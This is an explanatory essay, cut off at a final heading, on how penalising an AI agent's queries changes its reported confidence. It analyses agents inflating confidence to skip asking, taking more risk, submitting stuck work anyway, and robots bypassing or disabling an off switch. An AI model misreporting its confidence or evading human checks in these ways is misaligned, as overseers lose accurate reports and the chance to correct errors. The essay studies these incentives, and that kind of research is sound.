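# How Penalizing an AI Agent's Requests for Help Changes the Confidence It Reports

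## What does it mean for an agent to ask for help and to say how sure it is?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in a series of actions. Many agents can also stop and ask a person a question. For example, an agent might handle supplier invoices for an office manager. It pays or holds each invoice, and the right action is the one the manager would have chosen. The agent has a long record of her past decisions, so it can usually predict her answer. It can act on that prediction, or it can message her and wait. Messages interrupt her, so she may want an agent that asks less, and developers can train one by reducing its reward each time it asks. But the agent can ask less by learning her rules better, by accepting more mistakes, or by stating more confidence than it has.

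In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant that drafts a reply, predicts how the user will respond, and revises until it predicts the user will be satisfied. In any round, it can ask a clarifying question instead. Prediction saves the user from making corrections the assistant could have foreseen, such as pointing out a constraint it had misread. Zeng and colleagues point out that when only the user has the missing information, the prediction is a guess, and revising based on it leads to overconfidence.

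Suppose the invoice agent earns a reward of 1 for a right action and −1 for a wrong one. Before acting, it can ask the manager for the answer, which is always right. Each such request is a *query*, and it reduces the agent's reward by 0.2, the *query penalty*. The manager wants the agent to ask whenever its confidence is below 0.9. This is reasonable if 0.2 fairly reflects the value of her time, because an action with a 0.9 chance of being right is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, the same as a query (1 − 0.2).

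Assuming that the manager is always right is a simplification that favours asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a scripted stand-in for the human answers with a reliability of only 0.80, because a perfect answerer would have biased the experiment in favour of dialogue. If the manager were only that reliable, a query about an invoice would be worth 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the confidence below which the agent should ask would drop from 0.9 to 0.7.

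### Belief, report and decision

In an agent, having a doubt, stating it and acting on it are three separate things, whereas a colleague who says "not sure, I'll check" does all three at once.

The agent's *belief*, written p, is the probability that it is right, given its own information. If the manager paid six of the last ten invoices like this one, and the agent has nothing else to go on, its belief that paying is right is 0.6, whatever number it prints. The *reported confidence*, written r, is the number it prints. When r is higher than p, the difference is called *inflation*, which here implies nothing about intent. The agent also decides whether to query or to act.

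Any two of these can agree while the third differs:

- The agent's information supports 0.6, it reports 0.6, and it pays the invoice without asking. The decision is out of line.
- The agent's information supports 0.6 and it duly asks, but it reports 0.95 in the log. The report is out of line.
- The agent's information supports 0.6, it reports 0.95, and it pays. Report and decision fit each other perfectly, and the belief is out of line with both. Anyone watching sees a confident agent acting confidently.

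Language models show at least the first pattern, or something very like it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining to answer earned 0. Answering then beats declining on average only if confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and about 0.91 for a penalty of 10. The models' decisions hardly changed as the penalty rose to 100. On very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini followed this rule, given its own stated confidence, only about a quarter of the time. Its stated confidence was usable, but its decisions made little use of it. When Wang and colleagues applied the rule to the same confidence numbers, the model's penalty-adjusted score rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

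Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, found something similar in agents that had a tool for asking a human. They removed essential information from coding and database tasks and checked whether the agents asked for it. In 45% of the failures they classed under alignment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. The GPT models mostly went wrong earlier. They rarely detected that anything was missing, so they usually had no doubt to report or act on.

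Such results are harder to interpret because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, stated confidence is only a proxy for belief. A model that states 0.67 and answers anyway may be failing to act on its uncertainty, or its internal probability may be much higher than 0.67, in which case answering was reasonable but the stated confidence was inaccurate.

To measure a model's internal confidence more directly, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy on separate questions. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the time. It was more likely to decline when the earlier probability was lower, and equally likely to answer or decline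 when that probability was about 0.77. In a second model, Gemma 3 27B, they intervened directly by adding to its internal activity a pattern that distinguishes high-confidence from low-confidence trials. Depending on the direction of the intervention, the rate of declining ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%, so a confidence signal inside the model does drive the decision. The confidence that models stated in words was a separate reading of that signal. It was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it helped predict when the models would decline, even after accounting for the probabilities, so neither measure can simply be treated as the model's belief.

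How far an agent's belief, its report and its decision to ask can differ depends on who makes the decision. The assistants that Zeng and Trinh studied choose for themselves whether to ask. In other systems, a rule sends the question to the human when the reported confidence falls below a set level, the *ask threshold*. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a software-building system in which a reviewer model answers questions in the human's place, but leaves a question open for the human if its confidence is below 0.6. Similarly, in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves unsaid, and its instructions require it to ask once the rating reaches a set value. Rules like these force the report and the decision to agree, but the report can still differ from what the agent believes,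 and an agent that gains by asking less has a reason to change the number it reports.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers can't observe an agent's beliefs directly, so they usually compare its reported confidence with outcomes. Reported confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the share of statements that are correct at each confidence level, so 70% of the statements made at 0.7 should be correct. Agents can be far from calibrated. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at 22% of their tasks.

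The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*. Sort the predictions into groups by stated confidence, take the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that were right, ignore the sign, and average the gaps in proportion to group size. Here are ten invented invoices, seven of which the agent got right:

| Stated confidence | Invoices | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
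| 0.95 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.16. Ten cases are far too few for a real measurement. Even with many more cases, the result depends on how the analyst draws the groups, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a different choice can reverse the ranking of two methods. The measure also doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, so the agent's slight underconfidence on its best four invoices and its much larger overconfidence on the next four both count as error.

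Now suppose the agent reports 0.7 for every invoice. Seven of the ten were right, so its calibration error is zero, but its reports are useless to the manager. With her threshold at 0.9, the agent asks her about all ten invoices. If she lowers the threshold to 0.65, it asks about none, and three mistakes go through. The badly calibrated reports in the table are more useful to her because they lead the agent to ask about six invoices, including all three mistakes.

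The constant report lacks *discrimination*, the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A common measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant report scores 0.5, the same as random guessing, while the report in the table scores 0.79.

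The constant report also shows that good calibration doesn't prove a report is honest. Suppose the agent's information made it certain about the four best invoices and gave it even odds on the other six. Reporting 0.7 throughout then understates its belief by 0.3 on four invoices and overstates it by 0.2 on six. These errors cancel, so the report is still calibrated. Persistent miscalibration does show that the report differs from the belief, because a report that always equals the belief will be calibrated in the long run.

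### Paying for a truthful number

A simple reward for confidence reports can encourage an agent to exaggerate. Suppose the agent reports confidence r, and the manager adds r to its score if its action turns out right and subtracts r if it turns out wrong. If the agent believes the action has a 0.6 chance of being right, a truthful report of 0.6 scores 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12 on average, while a report of 0.9 scores 0.18 and a report of 1 scores 0.20.

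A *proper scoring rule* is a payment for a stated probability that is highest on average when the statement equals the belief. The best-known example is the quadratic or Brier score, which charges the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right action as 1 and a wrong one as 0. With the same belief of 0.6:

- Reporting 0.6 costs 0.16 if the action is right and 0.36 if it is wrong, so 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 on average.
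- Reporting 0.9 costs only 0.01 if the action is right but 0.81 if it is wrong, so 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33 on average.

The truthful report's average penalty is lower by 0.09, the square of the 0.3 inflation. In general, the average penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when r equals p. Truthful reporting is therefore best when only the score matters, but it may not be if the reported number also determines whether the agent is penalized for a query.

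### Where the reward comes from

In *reinforcement learning*, a system produces an output, some procedure gives that output a number called the *reward*, and training adjusts the system to make high-reward outputs more likely. The resulting way of choosing outputs is called the *policy*.

Nobody can write that procedure down for much of what people want from a language model. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) works around this problem in three steps (Lambert, 2025). Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect people's judgements about which responses are better, and then optimise the model towards responses that people would prefer. The second step produces a *reward model*, a network that gives each response a numerical score in place of a human judge. The reward model is a proxy, and Lambert warns that training can over-optimise against it. If the judges preferred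 answers that sound sure, the reward model would give those answers higher scores too.

*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the human judge with an automatic check, which typically gives 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 if it does not. This suits mathematics and code. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) objects that such a check rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, and gives "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake, so guessing can raise the reward but never lower it.

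A penalty for queries is one more term in this sum. Zeng and colleagues gave each conversation a task score from 0 to 1 and subtracted 0.01 times a measure of the user's effort, which rises with the number of turns and the length of the messages.

### Abstention as a stand-in for asking

Much of the relevant evidence comes from experiments in which the model has nobody to ask. It can only abstain, which *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines as refusing to answer. Such experiments are easy to run because they don't need a human on call, and abstaining resembles asking for help in that the model holds back when its confidence falls below some level. In one phase of their study, Kumaran and colleagues told the models that declining meant seeking an oracle's advice, but the models still output only a single digit and received no advice to act on.

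Abstaining resembles asking for help, but the payoffs differ. Lin and colleagues explain that the classic rule for abstaining compares the chance of error with a fixed penalty. The rule for handing a case to an expert compares the agent's expected loss with the expert's expected loss plus the penalty for asking. For an invoice on which the agent's belief is 0.7, acting is worth 0.4 on average, abstaining is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.8. An agent that can only act or abstain should therefore act, while one that can also ask should ask. The same is true for every belief between 0.5 and 0.9, so a model's low rate of abstention is a poor guide to how often it should ask.

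Asking helps an unsure agent only if the person knows the answer. If the manager doesn't know whether a delivery arrived, the agent takes the 0.2 penalty for asking and is still unsure. If she does know, her answer may lead to more than one correct action, because the agent can also use her ruling on this supplier for the next invoice. An agent that abstained would still be only 0.7 confident about that invoice.

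## What does a price on queries reward?

The query penalty works as a price, so training favours any change that saves questions without losing more reward elsewhere. Suppose the invoice agent used to ask about 40 invoices in every 100 and, after training, asks about 20. At least four different changes could explain the drop:

- The agent learned the manager's rules, so its belief now exceeds 0.9 on 20 invoices where it used to fall short.
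- The agent takes more risk. Its beliefs and reports are the same as before, but it now acts at 0.8 without asking.
- The agent inflates its reports. With an ask threshold of 0.9, it now gets to act by reporting 0.92 where its information supports 0.8.
- The agent has become wrongly sure. It stopped asking about some suppliers early on, never heard her answers about them, and now has a belief of 0.95 on invoices that it gets right 70% of the time.

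The manager receives half as many messages in every case, but only learning spares her extra mistakes.

### Asking less by learning or by taking risks

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated household robot trained to help a simulated resident, whom it could first ask what they needed. The robot worked with one resident for five days, or with three residents in rotation, and its reward included a penalty for each question. The trained robot often asked a lot at first, then asked less or levelled off as it built up a history. Its task accuracy stayed high even though it asked less than several of the alternatives tested, which is better evidence of learning than the drop in questions alone. A robot that had only become more willing to act without asking would also ask less, and a daily limit on questions makes the drop harder to interpret.

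A penalty on queries can also be too small to matter. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to grasp a cube and subtracted a fixed amount from its reward for each query. A hand-written rule let the arm ask only when its performance had worsened or stopped improving. With this rule, the arm grasped the cube every time and made about half as many queries as an arm that always asked. An arm that never asked succeeded 61% of the time. But an arm that asked at random moments did just as well as the rule-based arm with as few queries, so the timing hardly mattered on this easy task. The penalty was 0.05 per query, against total returns of nearly 200, and the arm that always asked still had the highest score after its penalties were subtracted.

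Risk-taking is easiest to see when one system reports the confidence and another is penalized for asking questions. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studied a router that receives a language model's answer with a confidence level, such as the share of repeated attempts that agree. The router either releases the answer or sends the question to a human expert. It is penalized for using the expert's time, but the penalty doesn't affect the model's confidence.

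In the simulations, the penalty for an error was 2, which is also the difference between a right and a wrong invoice. Raising the penalty for an expert review from 0 to 1 cut the share of questions sent to the expert from 48.7% to 18.7%, and accuracy fell from 90.0% to 80.2%. At a review penalty of 3, higher than the penalty for an error, the router sent no questions to the expert, and accuracy fell to 67.8%, the model's accuracy on its own. The router reduced reviews by releasing answers at lower confidence, without any inflation of the confidence itself.

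Saketos and colleagues also penalized the router for each question waiting in the expert's backlog. When they raised this penalty, the router again sent fewer questions and made more mistakes. The right threshold therefore depends on how busy the expert is, and the manager's threshold of 0.9 makes sense only while 0.2 is a fair value for her time.

### The agent's break-even belief

The agent's *break-even belief* is the belief at which asking and acting earn the same reward. If a query has price c, asking earns 1 − c.

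The reward for acting depends on whether anyone notices mistakes. Let d be the probability that someone notices a given error, and suppose that an unnoticed error earns 1, as if the action had been right. An agent with belief p earns 1 with probability p. With probability 1 − p it is wrong, and it then earns −1 with probability d and 1 with probability 1 − d, or 1 − 2d on average. Acting therefore earns

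p + (1 − p)(1 − 2d) = 1 − 2d(1 − p).

This is more than 1 − c when

p > 1 − c/(2d).

The agent gains by asking only when the loss it expects from noticed errors, 2d(1 − p), exceeds the price c. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the same comparison for answers that can be wrong by degrees, where consulting an expert is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than the fee. If someone notices every error (d = 1), the break-even belief is 1 − c/2. Saketos and colleagues derive the same threshold for their router when there is no queue and an error carries a loss of 2.

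The manager's own break-even belief stays at 0.9, because she suffers from every error, noticed or not. If she makes this the ask threshold, the agent's best report depends on how its break-even belief compares with hers:

| Query price (c) | Share of errors noticed (d) | Agent's break-even belief | Beliefs that the agent gains by misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.90 | None |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.90, as 0.90 or more |
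| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 to 0.90, as 0.90 or more |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.95, as less than 0.90 |

When each query carries a penalty of 0.2 and every error is noticed, the agent maximizes its reward by asking about exactly the invoices the manager wants to see, so it can do this by reporting its confidence honestly.

At a price of 0.6, an agent with a belief of 0.8 earns 0.6 on average by acting and only 0.4 by asking. An honest report of 0.8 would send the invoice to the manager, so the agent gains 0.2 by reporting 0.9 or more and acting instead. The manager loses 0.2, because the action is worth 0.6 to her and a query would have been worth 0.8.

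If the penalty for asking is 0.2 but half the errors go unnoticed, an agent with a belief of 0.85 earns 0.85 by acting and 0.8 by asking. It still gains a little, 0.05, by inflating its report.

At a price of 0.1, the agent has an incentive to underreport its confidence instead. With a belief of 0.92, it would earn 0.84 by acting and 0.9 by asking, but the rule would require it to act if it reported honestly. It does better to report less than 0.9, which lets it ask. The manager then answers questions that aren't worth her time.

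The agent has an incentive to misreport its confidence when its break-even belief differs from the manager's threshold. The same price of 0.2 keeps the agent honest when people notice every error and rewards inflated confidence when they notice half, so the price alone doesn't create the incentive. Setting the break-even belief, 1 − c/(2d), equal to the threshold of 0.9 gives the price that removes the mismatch, c = 0.2d, where d is the share of errors people notice. If people notice half the errors, the price should be 0.1, and if they notice a tenth, it should be 0.02. So the less closely people check the agent's work, the lower the price should be. If developers keep the price at 0.2 when people notice only a tenth of the errors, the break-even belief falls to zero and the agent gains by never asking. Estimating d is hard because there is no record of the errors people missed.

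Other parts of the reward can create a mismatch too. He and colleagues gave their robot a reward of 1 for correctly skipping a question and −1 for wrongly skipping one. With a penalty of c for asking, a necessary question earned 1 − c, but an unnecessary one earned −c, even though the robot could still help correctly after asking it. If p is the probability that skipping is correct, then skipping earns 2p − 1 on average and asking earns 1 − p − c, so the break-even belief is (2 − c)/3. When c is 0.2, the break-even belief is 0.6, far below the 0.9 that the same penalty gives the invoice agent. Removing the penalty would raise it only to 0.67. To reach 0.9, He and colleagues would have had to add a reward of 0.7 for each question.

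The scores that developers use to compare agents can also penalize questions. He et al. also report a measure that divides accuracy by 1 plus the number of questions per step. An extra question raises this score only if it raises the chance of success by more than the current score. So a robot that scores 0.6 should ask only when its confidence in its own choice is below 0.4, assuming that the answers it gets are right. Developers who chose agents by this measure would favour ones that ask very few questions.

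A mismatch leads to either risk-taking or inflated confidence, depending on whether the agent decides when to ask. An agent that decides for itself can report 0.8 on that invoice and act anyway, but one that must ask whenever its reported confidence is below a threshold can act only by reporting a higher number.

### Chow's rule and the exact number

The break-even formula is a version of *Chow's rule*, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which deals with pattern recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states the rule for a system that loses 1 for an error, c for a rejection and nothing for a right answer. The system does best to reject whenever its most likely answer has a probability of 1 − c or less. Right and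 wrong answers differ by 1 in that system, but right and wrong invoices differ by 2, so a query price of 0.2 corresponds to a loss of 0.1 for a rejection, and both give a threshold of 0.9.

Chow also showed that the error rate follows from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. Suppose the manager lowers her threshold from 0.90 to 0.88, and 5 more invoices in every 100 go through. Each had about an 11% chance of being wrong, so she should expect about 0.55 more errors per 100 invoices. She can calculate this without checking any of them, provided the agent reports its confidence honestly. If the agent has been reporting 0.92 when its confidence is 0.8, those invoices were already going through, and her calculation understates their errors.

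A decision made with a fixed threshold depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that with a rejection cost of 0.2, it is enough to know that the probability is above 0.8, and whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 doesn't matter. They used this to build a classifier that finds the side without estimating the probability, which is an advantage because probability estimates from neural networks can be unreliable. But since the exact probability doesn't affect the decision, a reward based only on the decision can't teach an agent to report the right number.

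When the agent's belief is 0.8 and the query price is 0.6, reports of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 all let it act and earn 0.6 on average. Reports of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.89 all make it ask and earn 0.4. The reward depends only on which side of the threshold the report falls. The price therefore determines which invoices give the agent a reason to inflate its report, but it does not determine how large the inflation will be.

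The same indifference weakens the favourable result for the matched case. When the price is 0.2 and people notice every error, an agent with a belief of 0.6 earns 0.8, the most it can, by reporting any number below 0.9. Reporting 0.6 honestly is therefore no better for the agent than reporting 0.2. If another part of training favours confident-sounding answers, it can push the report up to 0.89 without reducing what the agent earns here. The manager would still see the invoice, but the number would mislead her if she used it to decide which questions to answer first. Adding an accuracy score or drawing the price at random can make the agent's reward depend on the exact number it reports.

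### Answers the agent never hears

An agent can also become overconfident while honestly reporting its belief. Asking lets it compare the manager's answer with its own prediction, but when it acts without asking, it learns that it was wrong only if someone notices the mistake.

Suppose the agent is right about a new supplier's invoices 70% of the time. It asks about the first three, and its predictions match all three answers, which happens about a third of the time (0.7³). If it treats this record as its true accuracy, it becomes certain and stops asking, so it gets no more answers that could correct its estimate. Early bad luck does less harm because an agent that gets the first few wrong keeps asking, and the later answers correct its estimate.

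Saketos and colleagues found this pattern in a router that relied on simple averages of past results. In 100 runs with one small model on a set of mathematics problems, the share of questions it sent to the expert ranged from 15% to 31%, and its excess loss over the best possible policy ranged from 11 to 10,658. Runs that sent fewer questions to the expert did worse in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Their own router avoids the problem by using a pessimistic estimate, the low end of the range that fits the answers seen so far, so it keeps sending questions to the expert until the evidence is strong. It still learns more slowly at higher prices. Raising the price of a review from 0 to 1 increased its excess loss about sixfold, which Saketos and colleagues attribute to having fewer expert answers.

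Theorists call this kind of feedback *apple tasting*. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) define it as learning to make a yes-or-no prediction when the true answer appears only after a "yes". They studied how many mistakes a learner must expect over T decisions if one of the rules it is considering is always right. With full feedback, the number either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to T. With apple-tasting feedback, it can also grow in proportion to the square root of T. So for some problems, a learner whose mistakes would stay below a fixed limit with full feedback must expect on the order of 100 mistakes over 10,000 decisions with apple-tasting feedback.

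*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes a closely related problem. A classifier predicts whether an expert would disagree with a cheaper source of advice, and the learner consults the expert only if it predicts disagreement. When the classifier wrongly predicts agreement, the learner doesn't consult the expert and so doesn't discover the error. To fix this, the learner also consults the expert on a random sample of the cases where the classifier predicts agreement.

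Overconfidence of this kind also undermines Chow's rule. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best balance between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The manager could likewise set a stricter threshold for suppliers on which the agent is overconfident. But to identify those suppliers, she would need to check invoices that the agent never asked about.

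When people notice only some of the errors, a false belief can look just like an inflated report. Suppose an agent is right about a supplier 85% of the time and people notice half of its errors. Its recorded success rate is then 92.5%. An agent that doesn't allow for unnoticed errors has a belief of 0.925 and honestly reports it. An agent that does allow for them has a belief of 0.85, but with a query price of 0.2 its break-even belief is 0.8, so it also gains by reporting 0.925. Both agents act without asking and earn the same reward. They would make the same choice at every level of accuracy, because the first agent's recorded success rate rises above 0.9 exactly when its true accuracy rises above 0.8.

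### Inflation without intent

One objection is that the break-even calculation treats the agent as if it compared payoffs and picked the best report, which a language model trained by reinforcement learning may not do. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small gradient steps, and the model never has to decide to mislead anyone.

But training can inflate reported confidence without such a decision. A common method is to sample several responses to the same prompt and reinforce those that earn more than the average of the others. Suppose the agent's belief about an invoice is 0.8, the price is 0.6, and training samples eight reports. By chance, two are above 0.9 and lead to action, earning 0.6 on average. The other six lead to a query and earn 0.4. On average, each high report earns about 0.17 more than the mean of the other seven, and each low report earns about 0.06 less. Over many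 such invoices, training makes high reports more likely.

The objection is stronger when applied to what the agent will learn in training. If all eight reports are below 0.9, the agent asks for help every time and receives the same penalty every time. No report gets a higher reward than the others, so training doesn't reinforce any of them, however large the penalty for asking. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a model that can answer or abstain. If the model answers in every sample, changing the penalty for errors shifts all the rewards equally and doesn't affect how they compare.

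Their experiments also show that an incentive can have little effect on behaviour. They trained Qwen3-14B with a reward under which answering raises the expected reward only if the chance of being right is above a threshold stated in the prompt. When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of trivia questions the model answered fell by only about 2 percentage points. It fell by about as much for a comparison model whose reward did not depend on the stated threshold. Each run trained on only 504 questions, so longer training might have had a larger effect.

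A cruder change in the reward did affect what models learned. In earlier experiments by Terven and colleagues, some training runs penalized wrong answers, while others gave zero reward for both wrong answers and abstentions. On a score that penalized errors, training with the penalty produced better results for all three models on both datasets, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. Gradient training can therefore respond to coarse differences in reward, even if it misses finer ones.

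Telling a model the penalty has even less effect. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* stated the penalty for a question in six models' prompts, without training them on it. As the penalty rose from 1 to 10, the break-even belief fell from 0.82 until asking was never worthwhile. Three models asked every time at every penalty, and another asked 19% to 29% of the time throughout.

An incentive to inflate is therefore most likely to change an agent's reports if they already vary around the threshold. An agent that reports anything from 0.85 to 0.95 on similar invoices will sometimes act and sometimes ask, so training can compare the rewards. Training must also separate the invoices where inflation raises the reward from those where it doesn't. If the higher reports spread to invoices on which the agent's belief is 0.6, acting yields 0.2 instead of the 0.4 for asking, and training pushes those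 reports back down. An agent with good discrimination can inflate its reports only where doing so raises the reward, while an agent that can't tell the two groups of invoices apart will inflate its reports on both or neither.

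## What changes when the agent must obey the answer?

Whether the manager's answer is advice or an order matters only when she can be wrong. An agent that can ignore a bad answer is no worse off for hearing it, but an agent that must obey may do worse than if it had never asked, even when there is no penalty for asking.

### Free advice

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational agent never does better by ignoring free evidence than by collecting it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

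In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain the proof with a bet on a horse. A gambler can bet $1 or not bet, and a tipster offers her a free forecast. If she decides without listening, she has to choose one act for both possible forecasts, whereas listening first lets her choose the better act for each. She could still choose the same act for both, so listening is at least as good on average, and it is better if either forecast would change her mind. This holds even if the tipster is unreliable, as long as she has some view of how unreliable he is.

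The proof assumes that the gambler has the same acts to choose from after listening. It also assumes that she learns something definite, and Ahmed and Salow show that looking can leave her worse off if she doesn't. Suppose she glances at an unmarked dial whose hand can point in any of 60 directions, and she can tell its position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, she can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she now favours "even" when the truth is odd. The glance favours the wrong answer at every position, so she would do better to bet on odd or even without looking. This problem hardly arises when a manager types yes or no, because the agent can read the answer exactly.

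Wheeler reports in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* that the usual reply to apparent exceptions to Good's theorem is that they all involve a hidden downside to learning. A binding answer has such a downside, because whoever asks gives up the option of acting against it.

### When the answer binds

Suppose the agent proposes a payment, and the manager can approve it or block it. A good payment is worth 1, a bad one −1 and a blocked one 0. The agent assigns probability p, at least 0.5, to the payment being good, and the manager judges it correctly with probability h. A veto here only stops a payment, whereas in the earlier example the manager's answer always led to the right action.

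Asking and obeying earns 1 if the payment is good and she approves it, which has probability ph. It earns −1 if the payment is bad and she approves it by mistake, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − h). On average it is worth

ph − (1 − p)(1 − h) = h + p − 1.

Paying without asking is worth 2p − 1. The difference is h − p, so at a query price of c the agent gains by asking only if h − p is greater than c. It has to compare the manager's accuracy with its own:

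| Agent's belief (p) | Manager's accuracy (h) | Pay without asking | Ask, free to ignore her | Ask, must obey her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

With a penalty of 0.2 for asking, the agent should ask only when its belief that a payment is good is 0.7. When its belief is 0.9 and the manager's accuracy is 0.8, asking her and obeying is worse than not asking, even with no penalty. She would block 26% of such payments, and 69% of the blocked payments would be good. An agent that could ignore her would make the blocked payments anyway.

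Having to obey the manager's answer gives the agent a reason to inflate its report even without a penalty for asking. If the manager's accuracy is 0.8 and her ask threshold is 0.9, an agent with a belief of 0.85 gains 0.05 by reporting 0.9 and paying without asking. The manager also gains, because both want good payments, but only if the agent's belief is accurate. If its belief is 0.9 but such payments are good only 60% of the time, it expects to gain 0.1 by paying without asking but loses 0.2.

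Now suppose the agent earns 1 for every payment it completes, good or bad, and 0 for a blocked one. Paying without asking always earns 1, while asking earns, on average, the probability that the manager approves. If the agent's belief is 0.7 and the manager's accuracy is 0.95, that probability is 0.68, so asking lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.32 even with no penalty for asking. Even a perfect manager would block 30% of these payments.

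Rewarding this agent for asking doesn't solve the problem. If it received a reward of 0.2 for each query, it would ask whenever the chance of a veto was below 0.2, which with the same manager means whenever its belief is above about 0.83. It would ask her about the payments it was most sure of and make the doubtful ones without asking.

### The off-switch game

The same choice arises when the human's answer is to switch the agent off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game in which a robot has three options. It can carry out an action without consulting the human, propose the action and wait while she either allows it or switches the robot off, or switch itself off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to maximize her utility, but it doesn't know U.

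Suppose the human is rational, meaning she switches the robot off exactly when U is negative. Then waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. For a payment worth 1 or −1, the gain from waiting is 1 − p, the same as h − p with a perfect manager. The human's decision binds the robot, but she only orders what the robot would have chosen if it had known U, so it loses nothing by obeying. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the value of free information.

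The robot's incentive to wait depends on her decision following U. If the robot treated being switched off as a random event, like a lightning strike, waiting would never beat the better of its other two options. For a human who makes mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she allows the action with probability

1/(1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 0.5, she judges a payment worth 1 or −1 correctly about 88% of the time, so a robot with a belief of 0.9 does better to bypass her. Their own example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

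If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

σ² × (average slope of her approval probability) − |μ| × (probability that she overrides it).

The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human's approval rises steeply with U. The second is what the robot would lose if her overrides were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions about what shape the robot's belief and the human's mistakes take, and shows that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics.

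In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, making the robot more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty was accurate. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Economists have found cases in which overconfidence helps, but these depend on a conflict of interest. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, 2026) shows that an organization may prefer an overconfident employee if a well-calibrated one would react too weakly to what he learns.

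Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why an uncertain robot might still not defer. It might not value learning, or it might not be certain that deferring will teach it what people prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that, in their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources could disable the switch, gather the information and then decide.

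Later models are closer to the invoice agent. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent chooses between acting and asking, and the off-switch game is the special case in which the human always checks the request. The agent's incentive to ask comes from the reward it has learned and doesn't require uncertainty about what the human wants. If that reward favours finishing tasks, doubts about the human's preferences won't make the agent ask.

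*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) penalizes the human's checking as well as the agent's asking. If she trusts the agent and doesn't check, the request brings a penalty and no benefit. If she does check, her correction has to be worth more than the two penalties combined. If the agent asks only about risky payments, she also learns from the request that the payment is risky. If it asks about every payment, she learns nothing from the request and has to apply the same correction to risky and safe ones.

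### When the robot's model is wrong

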